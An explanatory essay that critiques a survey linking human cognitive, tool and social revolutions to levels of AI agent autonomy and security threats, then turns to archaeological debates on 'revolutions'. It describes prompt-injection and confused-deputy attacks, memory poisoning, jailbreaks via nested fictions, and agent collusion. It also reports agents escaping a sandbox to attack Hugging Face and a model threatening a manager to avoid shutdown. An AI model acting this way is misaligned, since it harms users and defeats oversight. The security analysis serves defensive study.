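# Cognitive, tool and social revolutions as analogies for the stages of AI agent autonomy

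## What is an AI agent, and what does it mean to compare it with human history?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, planning, using other software and reading the results, to reach a goal that a person has set. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, has learned from a very large body of text how to continue any text it receives. Companies began to market agents widely at the end of 2024. As of late 2026, they sell them to the public as assistants that handle email, write software and buy things. Because agents can act, they can do damage that a program limited to writing text cannot, and researchers have looked for ways to organize the resulting security problems.

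In *From Thinker to Society*, a survey of agent security, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) matched the cognitive, tool and social revolutions of human history with three levels of agent autonomy: thinking, acting through tools, and working in groups. They argued that each revolution brought new kinds of challenges, and that each step up in autonomy likewise brings new kinds of security problems. Whether that holds depends first on what an agent is, which is easiest to see from a single errand.

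### From language model to agent

Suppose a woman asks an AI to sort this week's email, find the invitation to the Lisbon workshop, and book her a flight and a hotel for under 700 euros. A language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open her inbox or pay an airline by itself. A developer therefore wraps the model in an ordinary program that can do those things, and gives the model a list of available operations, such as searching the mail, reading a message, looking up flights, and paying. Engineers call these operations tools.

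The program sends the model the woman's request together with the list. The model produces a tool call, a short text in a fixed format that names one operation and its details, such as a mail search for "Lisbon". The program runs the search, adds the results to the text so far and sends it all back to the model, which produces the next call. This cycle may repeat dozens of times, until the model produces a final report instead of another call or the program reaches a limit on steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, reduce such an agent to two lines of code: while it should continue, execute the next step. The model's output determines which step comes next and when to stop, whereas in simpler systems a programmer fixes the sequence in advance.

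Zhang and colleagues divide an agent into perception, brain, memory and action. On the Lisbon errand, perception turns the inbox, the attached invitation and the airline's web page into a form the model can process. They call the model the "brain". It breaks the errand into steps (find the dates, check the calendar, compare flights, book, reply to the organiser) and revises them when it finds that the cheapest flight lands after the workshop has started. Action consists of the agent's tool calls.

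An agent's memory can be short-term or long-term. Short-term memory is the text of the current session, up to the maximum length that the model can take in at once. Long-term memory is kept in a separate store. The program searches it for relevant entries and copies them into the text, so that an agent can "remember" from last spring that the woman avoids night flights. Stored memories can be hard to delete. OpenAI sells personal agents called dots, and Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that their owners cannot delete single memories and have to delete the whole dot to clear what it has retained.

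The woman's request, the developer's rules, a stranger's email and the contents of a web page all reach the model as text, and much of agent security follows from this. Developers mark which part is which and train models to give the user's words more weight, but the model processes its instructions and the stranger's email with the same machinery.

The errand can also be split among several agents, which together form a multi-agent system. A coordinating agent takes the woman's request and assigns the inbox to one agent, the flight search to another and the payment to a third. Each has its own tools and memory, and they communicate by message. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's "user" as whoever issues the initial request, whether human or AI. When a patient uses a chatbot that consults a specialised medical agent, the patient is the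 chatbot's user and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. In the Lisbon case, the paying agent never sees the invitation and gets the dates only from the coordinator. If the agent that reads the mail gets the dates wrong, the error passes through the coordinator to the paying agent.

### Autonomy and capability

An agent's capability is how well it performs, and its autonomy is how much it decides and does without a person choosing or approving each step. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can set autonomy independently of capability. To show this, they keep the model, tools, computer and request the same and vary only the user's role, of which they describe five.

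The five roles also apply to the Lisbon trip, and the model is equally capable in each. As an *operator*, the woman plans the trip herself, and the agent suggests search terms when she opens a travel site. As a *collaborator*, she divides the steps with the agent and can take over any of the agent's steps. As a *consultant*, she comments on the agent's plan and answers its questions but no longer does the work. As an *approver*, she accepts or rejects the steps that need her consent, such as payment. As an *observer*, she only watches.

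Permission covers both which tools an agent may use and which steps need a person's approval. Feng and colleagues distinguish the two and call the range of available tools "agency". An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background unsupervised has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An agent that has a browser and a code editor but must ask before it acts has a lot of agency and little autonomy.

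Commercial products let people adjust both what an agent can reach and what it needs approval to do. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* (2026) describes Lockdown Mode, a setting that switches off certain ChatGPT tools and restricts browsing to stored copies of pages. This limits the model's access without changing its skill. An agent such as a dot can also draft an email and then wait for its owner's consent to send it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) turns the same idea into a rule for organisations. It gives each agent one rating for what it can do and another for what its owner allows, and the first informs the second but doesn't determine it.

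In practice the two tend to rise together, since people hand over more to an agent that fails less. But *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) points out that autonomy grows only as outside direction and oversight become rarer or weaker. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the risks to people grow as users give up more control, and that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that write and run their own code beyond limits set beforehand.

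Measurement further blurs the distinction between capability and autonomy. Most evaluations of autonomy rely on tests of capability, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks. This is a problem for any scheme that ranks agents by level. An agent that can buy plane tickets but must wait for approval each time is capable but not very autonomous, and a ranking based only on its tools will place it too high.

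### What agents do in late 2026

Ordinary subscribers can now buy an agent that does something close to the Lisbon errand. In December 2026 OpenAI opened dots to its ChatGPT Plus customers. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot can work with the email and calendar its owner connects, log in to websites with a saved password if the owner agrees, and pay through a digital wallet that hides the card details from both the dot and the shop. The owner reviews and approves every purchase. Owners can also write their own rules, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a separate check before a dot acts.

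For longer jobs, the company sells another agent, ChatGPT Work, which breaks a project into smaller steps and can work on it for hours, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* reports that the user again chooses what the agent can access, when it checks in and when it needs approval.

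Agents have advanced furthest in software. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task by how long a skilled person would need to do it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed some tasks that would take a person about 16 hours, or two working days, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, though METR cautions that measurements at that length are noisy. Later models are stronger. In November 2026, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

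Agents can reliably complete only much shorter tasks. Mythos Preview's 16 hours fall to four if it must succeed four times out of five, according to a figure Naam cites in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam also examined data that Google and OpenAI (most recently in *Research acceleration* (2026)) have released on AI work inside their own companies. Agents reached the same success rate only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task by how long it takes a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist might finish up to ten times faster. Benchmarks also need tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, and most office work is messier than that. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real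 tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. The six included the two strongest models on Epoch's capabilities index, but none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

So the same agent may complete two days of well-specified programming but fail at a vague fifteen-minute task. This matters for security because the agent's ability makes it worth attacking, and its unreliability means it can do harm even without an attacker.

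### Security, prompt injection and the confused deputy

Agent security includes protection against adversaries who try to turn an agent against its user or other people, and protection against harmful actions by the agent itself. Many engineers call only the first "security" and the second "safety", but for agents the remedies overlap so much that the distinction is awkward. For example, a rule that stops an agent from paying unknown accounts works whether a thief or a mistake prompted the payment. Agents themselves have already caused harm. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* recounts how OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated environment in 2026 and mounted a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

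The best-known attack on agents is prompt injection. An attacker plants text in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. For example, the Lisbon hotel's confirmation email could include a line in pale grey type telling assistants that process the message to end their replies with a haiku. If the agent then ends its note to the workshop organiser with a haiku the woman never asked for, the hotel has controlled part of what the agent wrote.

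The same trick has worked with more at stake. In a 2025 test, a user asked ChatGPT to search the day's email for information about new employees' work processes, and one message contained instructions to collect staff names and addresses and submit them to a supposed compliance system. ChatGPT followed those instructions half the time, according to OpenAI's account, reported by the Japanese news site @IT in *ChatGPTを「AIへのプロンプトインジェクションは防げない」前提で守る方法 OpenAIが解説* (2026).

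A confused deputy is a program that misuses its legitimate permissions because someone without those permissions tricked it. The programmer Norm Hardy, who named the problem in 1988, gave the example of a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable software) that could write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. The same folder held the billing records. A user who wasn't allowed to change those records asked the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote them. An agent with access to a calendar can be misused in the same way. A colleague who cannot see the woman's diary may be able to learn which evenings she is free by emailing her agent.

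Prompt injection concerns how an outsider's instruction reaches an agent, while the confused deputy problem concerns whose authority is used to carry it out. Serious attacks on agents usually combine the two, but each can occur alone. The haiku was a prompt injection that gave the hotel no access it lacked, and Hardy's compiler was a confused deputy even though nobody hid instructions in anything it read.

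### Three uses of an analogy

Reasoning by analogy means using a familiar case, the source, to understand a less familiar one, the target. For example, @IT reports that OpenAI reasons about prompt injection by comparing an agent (the target) to a customer-service worker (the source), who acts for an employer but hears all day from outsiders, some of whom lie.

A comparison like this can *illustrate*, for example by quickly showing a newcomer why an agent might obey an email. It can do this even if workers and models have little else in common. It can also *suggest hypotheses*. Firms assume that callers will fool some of their staff, so they cap the refunds that staff can grant. OpenAI took from this the idea of limiting the damage that a deceived agent can do, instead of relying on a filter to catch every deceptive message. Engineers can test that idea on agents, after which its origin hardly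 matters.

People can also use the comparison to *predict*. Someone might argue that agents will grow harder to fool with practice, because customer-service workers do. The source then has to serve as evidence, and how strong that evidence is depends on how closely the causes match in the two cases. Workers improve because they remember the caller who fooled them and want to keep their jobs. An agent may have no equivalent of that memory or that motive.

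An analogy can work well for some of these uses and badly for another. In the early nineteenth century, Thomas Young compared light with sound and with ripples on water. The comparison still helps students see how two beams can cancel each other out, and it helped persuade physicists to accept the wave theory of light. It also led them to expect that light, like sound, must travel through a medium. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for effects of that medium in 1887 and found none.

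The three-revolutions analogy works well as an illustration because a thinker, a doer and a society are easy to remember. It is also a low-risk source of hypotheses, since anyone can check whether groups of agents have problems that single agents lack. But its use for prediction needs testing, because the human past is evidence about agents only if the three revolutions happened in that order and each changed the dangers people faced through causes that also operate in software.

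## What does the three-revolutions analogy claim about AI agents?

Zhang and colleagues proposed the analogy in March 2026 as part of the Hierarchical Autonomy Evolution (HAE) framework, which classifies security threats. Earlier surveys had sorted threats by the stage of a model's development, by qualities such as privacy and fairness, or by the agent's parts. Zhang and colleagues objected that these schemes don't show how a single fault changes as an agent gains new powers. A hallucination, meaning a false statement that a model presents as true, is only misinformation when the model can only write text. Once the model has tools, the same falsehood may lead it to delete the wrong file, and in a network of agents the falsehood may spread to every other agent.

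### Thinker, Doer and Society

The lowest of the three levels is cognitive autonomy, or the "Thinker". It covers reasoning, planning and memory, including techniques that make a model compare several plans or review its own failures. Zhang and colleagues list three threats at this level. Indirect prompt injection reaches the agent through a web page or email. In cognitive hijacking, the attacker manipulates the model's reasoning, for instance by placing a forbidden request inside nested fictional scenarios or working up to it over many harmless-looking turns. In memory corruption, the attacker plants false entries in the agent's long-term store, which may have no effect for weeks until the agent retrieves them.

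Executional autonomy, the "Doer", adds tools. An action controller sits between the plan and the tools, breaking the plan into single operations and checking whether the agent has permission for each. The threats at this level include the confused deputy and tool abuse, in which someone uses an agent's ordinary tools for a bad purpose, such as sending fraudulent emails. Another threat is environmental damage, which ranges from deleted files to faulty code in factory machinery. There are also unsafe action chains, whose steps are harmless individually but harmful in combination. For example, a bank's agent may be allowed to read a customer's transactions and to send emails, but it shouldn't email the transactions to a stranger.

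At the level of collective autonomy, the "Society", agents exchange messages, divide up roles and sometimes reorganise their own teams. They may collude, for example, when a coordinating agent splits a forbidden job into pieces so small that no single worker can recognise it. They may infect one another with text that makes each reader pass it on. The whole system may also collapse if one overloaded agent holds up the others that depend on it.

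The boundaries between the levels are less clear than the names suggest. Zhang and colleagues classify indirect prompt injection by where the weakness lies, so they assign it to the Thinker even if it ends in an unauthorised payment. Yet they assign the confused deputy to the Doer, although they trace it to the same weakness, the model's inability to separate instructions from data. An agent also needs a tool to fetch a planted email before it can be deceived by one, so a Thinker deceived this way already has some of the Doer's tools.

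The HAE levels rank an agent's equipment and its connections to other agents, not its autonomy in the sense of how much it decides without a person's approval. Three agents that plan the Lisbon trip together form a Society even if they ask the woman before every booking, while a single agent that spends her money without asking is only a Doer.

### The three principles, and the path of one error

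Zhang and colleagues state three principles. First, autonomy evolves along a fixed pathway, from cognition to execution to the collective, and each expansion produces new threats. Second, weaknesses at one level open the way to attacks at a higher one. Third, risk grows non-linearly, because a group's dangers emerge from interaction among its members and can't be found by adding up the dangers of each member.

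Weaknesses can pass from one level to another. Suppose an attacker gets a false entry into the Lisbon agent's long-term memory, saying that the workshop now collects its fees through a different bank account. Weeks later, the woman asks the agent to pay her registration fee. The program retrieves the entry, the model uses it to plan the payment, and the agent pays the attacker. The permission check doesn't block the payment because she allows the agent to pay fees. Zhang and colleagues call this step from a corrupted memory to a harmful act "vertical escalation."

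The agent then sends the "new" account details to the agents of four colleagues attending the same workshop (horizontal propagation). Those agents trust the message, store the entry, make the same payment and write to further colleagues (systemic amplification). Zhang and colleagues' own example involves a malicious script instead of a bank account but follows the same steps.

The principle of propagation is plausible because each step in the example uses mechanisms that agents need for their ordinary work. The example gives less support to the idea that group dangers differ fundamentally from individual ones. Each colleague's agent has the same memory corruption as the first, and memory belongs to the Thinker, so the error has returned to the lowest level. The group makes the error spread faster. If each deceived agent deceives more than one other on average, the number deceived grows exponentially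 until few agents are left to deceive. Collusion is a better example of an emergent danger, since a group may behave unacceptably even when every agent in it behaves acceptably.

### Four classes of harm

The framework also grades the consequences of an attack. A *cognitive bypass* is a temporary error, such as when an attacker tricks a model into giving one forbidden answer. *State corruption* persists, because a poisoned memory can affect any later task. A *reality breach* causes harm outside the agent, such as lost money or broken machinery. A *systemic cascade* spreads through a network of agents. In the Lisbon example, the false entry is state corruption, the payment is a reality breach and the spread among colleagues is a systemic cascade.

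Zhang and colleagues apply the scale in a table of 46 entries, mostly attacks and tests, some of which appear at two levels. The 17 entries for the Thinker are 11 bypasses and 6 corruptions, all 13 for the Doer are reality breaches, and all 16 for the Society are systemic cascades. They conclude from this that the kind of risk changes as autonomy rises. But they give every Doer entry one class of harm and every Society entry another, so the table restates the conclusion and is not separate evidence for it.

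Some entries also fit their class badly. One study, classed as state corruption, found that models make poor use of information in the middle of a long text, which is neither an attack nor a lasting change. Another, classed as a cascade, showed that someone can work out private facts by combining harmless answers from several agents. This is a real problem for groups of agents, but nothing spreads from one agent to another.

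### How much work the history does

The analogy takes up only two sentences of the introduction, one for the match between revolutions and levels and one for the claim about new kinds of challenges. Zhang and colleagues do not date the revolutions or give an example of a challenge that any revolution brought.

They draw on human history again at the start of their chapter on groups of agents, where they compare multi-agent systems with the development of human organisations from individual labour through hierarchical collaboration to society. Unlike the sequence in the introduction, this one omits thought and tools and makes hierarchy a separate stage.

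Zhang and colleagues cite no historian or archaeologist among their 110 references. The nearest is the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose distinction between fast and slow thinking they use to describe models that reason before they answer. Kahneman wrote about how people think, but not about when they began to think that way. Zhang and colleagues also mention agent teams that copy the job titles of a software company, but this compares the agents with a modern firm.

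Cutting these passages would leave the levels, the threats, the path of propagation and the classes of harm intact. The history could still matter to the claims that the levels come in a fixed order and that each is a break with the one before.

The analogy supports the order of the stages only if the human revolutions came in the same sequence, which is doubtful because stone tools are far older than the art and ornaments usually cited as signs of a cognitive revolution. Engineering partly justifies the order, since an agent needs some way to choose actions before it can use tools sensibly, and it must be able to send messages before it can join a group. But developers can build a Society without first building a Doer. Zhang and colleagues' examples of collective autonomy include CAMEL, in which two models play a user and an assistant and talk to each other, and a method in which several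 models debate a question to improve the answer. Neither needs tools beyond the exchange of text.

The claim of a break has better support in engineering. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with a constrained Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of decisions over time. At each step the agent is in some state, chooses an action and moves to a new state with a certain probability. It aims to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less, while keeping the expected sum of each kind of cost, such as money lost or private data exposed, below a set limit.

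Each new capability changes a different part of this model:

- Memory enlarges the state, which becomes a pair (o, m): what the agent observes now and what it has stored. The agent computes each new m from the old one, its last action and the latest observation, so an attacker can plant something today that affects a decision next month.
- Tools enlarge the set of actions, and some of the new actions are irreversible.
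- Other agents make the next state depend on their choices as well as the agent's own.

Memory enlarges an agent's state, tools enlarge its set of actions, and groups increase the number of agents, which is a reason to expect different problems from each. This reasoning would hold even if human history had contained no revolutions. It doesn't show how serious the differences are, and it doesn't imply an order, since a developer can make these changes in any sequence.

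### Unpredictable threats and an earlier framework

Zhang and colleagues write that each expansion of an agent's abilities brings "unpredictable new threats". But they also want their framework to guide the design of defences, which requires some idea of what those threats will be. Their own explanations make the threats look fairly predictable, since an attacker can poison an agent's memory or misuse its tools once it has them.

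Both statements can be true if the target of an attack is predictable and the method is not. A developer who adds memory can expect attacks on it without knowing how they will work. But then the framework predicts only that attackers will target whatever developers add, and that prediction doesn't require three levels or three revolutions. Every threat in the table had already been described in a publication, so the table does not show that the framework can be used to predict threats. An ability that agents do not yet have would be a better test, but the framework contains no fourth level and no rule for deriving one.

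Another difficulty is that Zhang and colleagues call their framework the first to sort agents' security threats systematically by degree of autonomy, although their comparison of existing schemes includes one that Su and colleagues had published nine months earlier. Su and colleagues define five levels of autonomy and name the level at which each threat first emerges. The levels are scripted chatbots; voice assistants such as Siri; agents that plan, remember and use tools; agents that revise their own strategies; and fully autonomous agents with lasting goals, like the operating system Samantha in the film *Her*.

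Zhang and colleagues reply that this earlier scheme focuses on single agents and treats groups as an extension. That is largely fair, although Su and colleagues do list collusion and cascading failure as new risks at their highest level. The HAE framework is new in giving groups of agents their own level, which is a narrower novelty than Zhang and colleagues suggest. The two schemes differ more over the earlier levels. For Su and colleagues, the risks of long-term memory, planning and tools all emerge at Level 3, so the Thinker and the Doer appear at the same level. Like Zhang and colleagues, they call each new level a "qualitative shift", but they reach that view without appealing to human revolutions.

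### Rival ladders

Engineers ranked machines by autonomy long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the agents that organisations build for themselves, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea vehicles. The best-known descendant is the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for self-driving cars. According to *Defining AI Agents*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted that scale for AI agents. These scales describe how control passes from a person to a machine without relying on a theory of civilisation.

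Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Position* (2023). By AGI they mean roughly a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. They rate performance from "emerging" to "superhuman", separately for narrow and general systems. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses these terms, equating human-level AI with "Competent AGI". A separate scale in *Position* describes an AI's role in people's work, from no role to fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes the higher roles possible, but designers and users decide which role to adopt.

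Two of their observations don't fit the HAE framework well. Some risks shrink as systems improve, because an expert system makes fewer obvious mistakes, even if it threatens more jobs. The order in which systems acquire skills can also vary, so Morris and colleagues warn that a model might learn a lot of chemical engineering before it learns to reason well about ethics, which would be a dangerous combination.

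OpenAI's levels come closest to the HAE sequence. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. OpenAI placed itself at the first level in July 2024, and PYMNTS reported that the third level was for systems that could act on a user's behalf for several days. As in the HAE framework, reasoning comes before action, and the top level refers to something social. But OpenAI's "organization" is an AI that can do an organization's work, whether or not it consists of many agents.

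*Understanding Cognition-Induced Risks in Agentic AI Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses three levels, defined by what an agent can represent. Physical cognition covers data, objects and causes; social cognition adds other agents; and self-referential cognition adds the agent's own states and decisions. No level is defined by tool use, and a single agent can reach the highest level. The paper focuses mainly on harm to people, such as lost skills, emotional dependence and the loss of control over systems that resist shutdown.

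Wang and colleagues find evidence for all three levels in current models, so the levels are not periods in time either. They use the same experiment at the lowest and highest levels. In it, a model threatened to expose a manager's secrets to prevent its own shutdown.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) rates AI agents on a six-level scale borrowed from Mirsky, from 0 to 5, on which an agent rises by recognising its limits. The agents it describes could send email, run commands and manage files, but it places them only at Level 2. More tools would not have raised their level, because they could not reliably tell when a task was beyond them and hand it over to a person.

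The table compares seven ladders.

| Ladder | Stages, lowest first | What separates them | Where tools and groups come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3: Thinker, Doer, Society | What an agent can use and whom it works with | Tools at the second stage, groups at the third |
| Su and colleagues | 5: tool, consultant, collaborator, reflective agent, value-aligned agent | Memory, planning, reflection and independence | Tools arrive with long-term memory at the third stage, most group risks at the fifth |
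| Wang and colleagues | 3: physical, social, self-referential | What an agent can represent | No stage for tools; other agents at the second |
| Feng and colleagues | 5: user as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer | How much the user takes part | Neither forms a stage |
| Mitchell and colleagues | 5: simple processor, router, tool call, multi-step agent, fully autonomous agent | Who controls the flow of the program | Tools at the third stage, before multi-step work; groups are a separate feature |
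| Morris and colleagues, autonomy scale | 6: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert, agent | The AI's role in the work | Neither forms a stage |
| OpenAI, as listed by Axios | 5: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators, organizations | What the AI can accomplish | Action at the third stage, an organisation's work at the fifth |

Even ladders that include the same ability may put it at different levels. Zhang and colleagues put planning before tools, Mitchell and colleagues put a single tool call before multi-step work, and Su and colleagues introduce planning and tools together. The HAE framework puts prompt injection at its lowest level, while Su and colleagues first include it at the second of their five levels.

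Much of this disagreement is harmless because the ladders serve different purposes. A company deciding when a person must approve a payment does not need a scale of self-knowledge. But the disagreement weakens the case that agents must follow any one sequence. A different ladder can also suggest a different human comparison. Wang and colleagues, for instance, compare the possible growth of self-identity in AI to children gradually becoming aware of themselves. If agents can resemble either a civilisation or a child, depending on which abilities an author ranks, the resemblance is weak evidence about what they will do next.

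### What the ladders are useful for

The practical case for such ladders is stronger. Researchers have published attacks on agents under dozens of names, and classifying them by capability helps developers find the relevant ones. A developer building a single agent can leave most of the Society's threats for later. The classification can also show where defences are missing. Zhang and colleagues find that defences are least mature for groups of agents, where developers have made progress on authenticating messages between agents but have no complete way to contain a cascade.

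Dividing agents into stages also helps match defences to their permissions. For the Thinker, Zhang and colleagues discuss filters on incoming text and training against hostile inputs. For the Doer, they add isolated environments, only the permissions the job requires, and a record of what led to each action. These measures make sense regardless of which abilities came first.

Feng and colleagues extend this matching by proposing autonomy certificates. An outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool. To find an agent's level, testers would first let it work alone, then gradually allow more help from a user until it reached a chosen success rate. An agent that needed less help would receive a higher level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*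 adopts the five user roles for a similar purpose and calls for stricter controls as the user becomes less involved.

An agent's level can still make it seem safer than it is. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that earns money on its own with one that needs a user's approval to do so. The second looks safer, but if the user can approve with a simple click, the risks are similar. A security team assessing the Lisbon agent would therefore need to know what the agent remembers, what it can pay for, which other agents it writes to, and whether the woman reads the requests she approves. The HAE levels cover all of these except her approval, for which scales based on the user's role are more useful.

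## What do historians mean by a technological revolution?

The Australian archaeologist V. Gordon Childe popularised the idea that prehistory had revolutions. Brami (2019), in *The Invention of Prehistory and the Rediscovery of Europe*, dates his full scheme to 1936. It had three revolutions: the Neolithic, in which people took up farming; the Urban, which produced the first cities and states; and the Industrial. These differ from the three that Zhang and colleagues use. Childe's list has no cognitive revolution, new tools play a part in all three of his revolutions, and only the Urban Revolution resembles a social one. But Childe defined what he meant by a revolution and explained how to recognise one, which Zhang and colleagues do not.

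### Childe's test and his ten signs of a city

Childe took the Industrial Revolution as the pattern for the earlier two. *The Urban Revolution* (1950), his best-known statement of the idea, defines a revolution as the culmination of a progressive change in a community's economy and social organisation that caused or accompanied a dramatic rise in population. He did not mean a sudden, violent catastrophe. The rise should appear as an obvious bend in a graph of population over time, as it does for England at the Industrial Revolution. Childe inferred that there must have been two earlier bends, although there are no population counts from those times.

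This test is useful because a supposed revolution could fail it. It leaves open what caused what, and whether technology drives social change at all is a separate dispute. The test is also hard to apply, because Childe had to estimate ancient populations from the remains of houses and from peoples of recent times. He put hunter-gatherers on ordinary land in North America at 0.1 people per square mile or fewer, and the farmers of some Pacific islands at 30 or more. But the two groups' densities could be close. Some fishing peoples of the Pacific Northwest exceeded 1 person per square mile without farming, while the highest figure on record for farmers in North America before Columbus was just under 2. For cities, he instead counted the people living together in one built-up area. The largest Neolithic village then known in Europe had 52 one-room houses, while the cities of Sumer, in what is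 now southern Iraq, held between 7,000 and 20,000 people. Those figures show that settlements became much larger, which could happen without a jump in the total population.

The engine of the Urban Revolution, in Childe's account, was surplus food. Early farmers could grow a little more than they ate, but too little to feed anyone who did no farming. About 5,000 years ago, irrigation along the Nile, the Tigris and Euphrates, and the Indus increased the surplus, and boats and carts made it possible to collect it in a few places. Whoever controlled the granary could then feed people who grew nothing. Childe listed ten features that set the earliest cities apart from any village:

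1. a larger and denser population than any earlier settlement had;
2. full-time craftsmen, merchants, officials and priests, who did not produce their own food;
3. a tax or tithe that farmers paid to a god or a divine king;
4. monumental public buildings, such as temples and pyramids;
5. a ruling class that did no manual work;
6. writing and a notation for numbers;
7. arithmetic, geometry and astronomy, and with them a calendar;
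8. sophisticated styles of art, the work of full-time artists;
9. regular long-distance trade in raw materials;
10. a state in which membership depended on where people lived and no longer on kinship.

Childe left particular tools off the list because he wanted criteria that also covered the Maya of Central America, who built cities without metal tools, ploughs, wheeled carts or sailing boats. He made prehistoric revolutions famous and thought economic innovations drove them, but he did not think a society needed any fixed set of tools before it could build cities.

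Childe's tenth feature is membership based on residence rather than kinship, which protected craftsmen who had left their kin. No single village could feed a smith or a woodcarver all year, but each could feed one for a week or so, so a specialist could live by travelling from village to village. To do this, he had to leave his kin group. Childe argued that before there were states, only a person's kin guaranteed his safety and his property, so society had to reorganise itself to protect people who no longer had kin around them. In return for the city's protection, craftsmen came to depend on the temple or the court and sank into the lower classes.

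Childe's travelling craftsmen could illustrate the new challenges that Zhang and colleagues attribute to each revolution, but the example is awkward because the danger came from specialisation, which began before cities, and the Urban Revolution partly remedied it. The evidence is also thin. Childe reasoned from Maori tattooers and woodcarvers and from metalworkers in recent societies, and he admitted that archaeologists could hardly expect to find proof of the first travelling specialists.

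### Hindsight, Europe and the hunt for firsts

Archaeologists have since collected far more evidence about early farming, and it does not fit Childe's account well. He believed that people in Mesopotamia first cultivated wheat and barley and that farming spread from there to peoples who invented little for themselves. Frieman (2020), in *'Revolutions So Remote'*, summarises genetic and botanical studies suggesting that people domesticated crops in many places and over long periods. Some cultivated plants for a time and gave it up before they came to depend on farming.

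The 1950 definition allows a revolution any amount of preparation, so slow change is consistent with it. The abandoned experiments with cultivation are a bigger problem for Childe's scheme, a stage theory in which societies develop through distinct stages in a fixed order. He took his stages of "savagery", "barbarism" and "civilisation" from nineteenth-century anthropology. If people could begin to cultivate and then stop, cultivation did not set a society on a path to villages and then cities.

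Frieman also objects that scholars identify revolutions with hindsight. Growing crops and making metal tools count as revolutionary because they matter to us, and the label leaves out the complex relationships through which people adopted them. The standard is also European. Childe inherited theories that treated industrial Europe as the high point of human progress, and similar assumptions helped to justify colonial rule. Ranking farming so highly still has consequences. When the Aboriginal author Bruce Pascoe suggested that Indigenous Australians had cultivated plants and managed the land, he met disbelief, harassment and racist abuse.

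According to Frieman, we can learn from the earliest example of a tool or a crop that it was available to certain people, but almost nothing about how they lived or why others copied them. Such discoveries make headlines, and they look like the revolution itself if we assume that a revolution begins with an invention. The next excavation can change the date of the earliest example. This weakens any timeline that gives each revolution a starting date, because the date depends partly on where archaeologists have dug.

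Childe wrote for the general public as well as for specialists, and his vocabulary spread. Greene (1999), in *V. Gordon Childe and the vocabulary of revolutionary change*, traces its influence on historians, especially historians of technology, into the 1990s, and notes that Childe changed his terms and analogies significantly between 1928 and 1957. A later writer who refers to a "Neolithic Revolution" may therefore be using a meaning that Childe had revised.

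Michael E. Smith, an archaeologist who reassessed Childe's paper in *V. Gordon Childe and the Urban Revolution* (2009), accepts much of the new evidence but still uses the word "revolution". In *Ur, a city from the Urban Revolution* (2012), he notes that outside politics the word usually implies change that is both major and rapid. The speed is harder to defend than the scale. Early in the study of any transformation, archaeologists have few sites and poor dates, so change looks abrupt, and further digging shows that it took longer. Inequality is older than states, and some societies had towns before states. Smith holds that the parts of the Urban Revolution developed at different speeds in different regions rather than all together.

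Smith argues that the result was nonetheless radical. Farming households that had largely run their own affairs became subjects who paid taxes, obeyed officials and sometimes lived in servitude. He considers this a more drastic change in social life than the beginning of farming or the Industrial Revolution, but he offers no scale for comparing the three, so the ranking is a judgment. The underlying point, that a society can change completely without anybody living through a sudden break, does not depend on the ranking. If that point is right, knowing that a change was a revolution may not help us judge its timing.

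### The Industrial Revolution slows down

Historians also came to see the Industrial Revolution, Childe's model, as a longer process. In the 1960s many economists pictured it as a "take-off", a term from Walt Rostow, who argued that a country passes from stagnation to self-sustaining growth within a few decades. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole's 1962 statistical history of the British economy seemed to support this view. In their estimates, growth accelerated sharply in the 1780s and 1790s and remained fast in the early nineteenth century.

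Few direct records of output survive from the eighteenth century, so Deane and Cole built their index of output from substitutes, as Harley explains in a review essay on their *British Economic Growth, 1688-1959*. They used population for the main trend in farming and services, which together made up nearly three quarters of the index in 1700, and the volume of foreign trade for the larger manufacturing industries. The index speeds up in the 1740s because population did, and again in the 1780s because trade did. This made it close to circular for Deane and Cole to then explain economic growth by population and trade.

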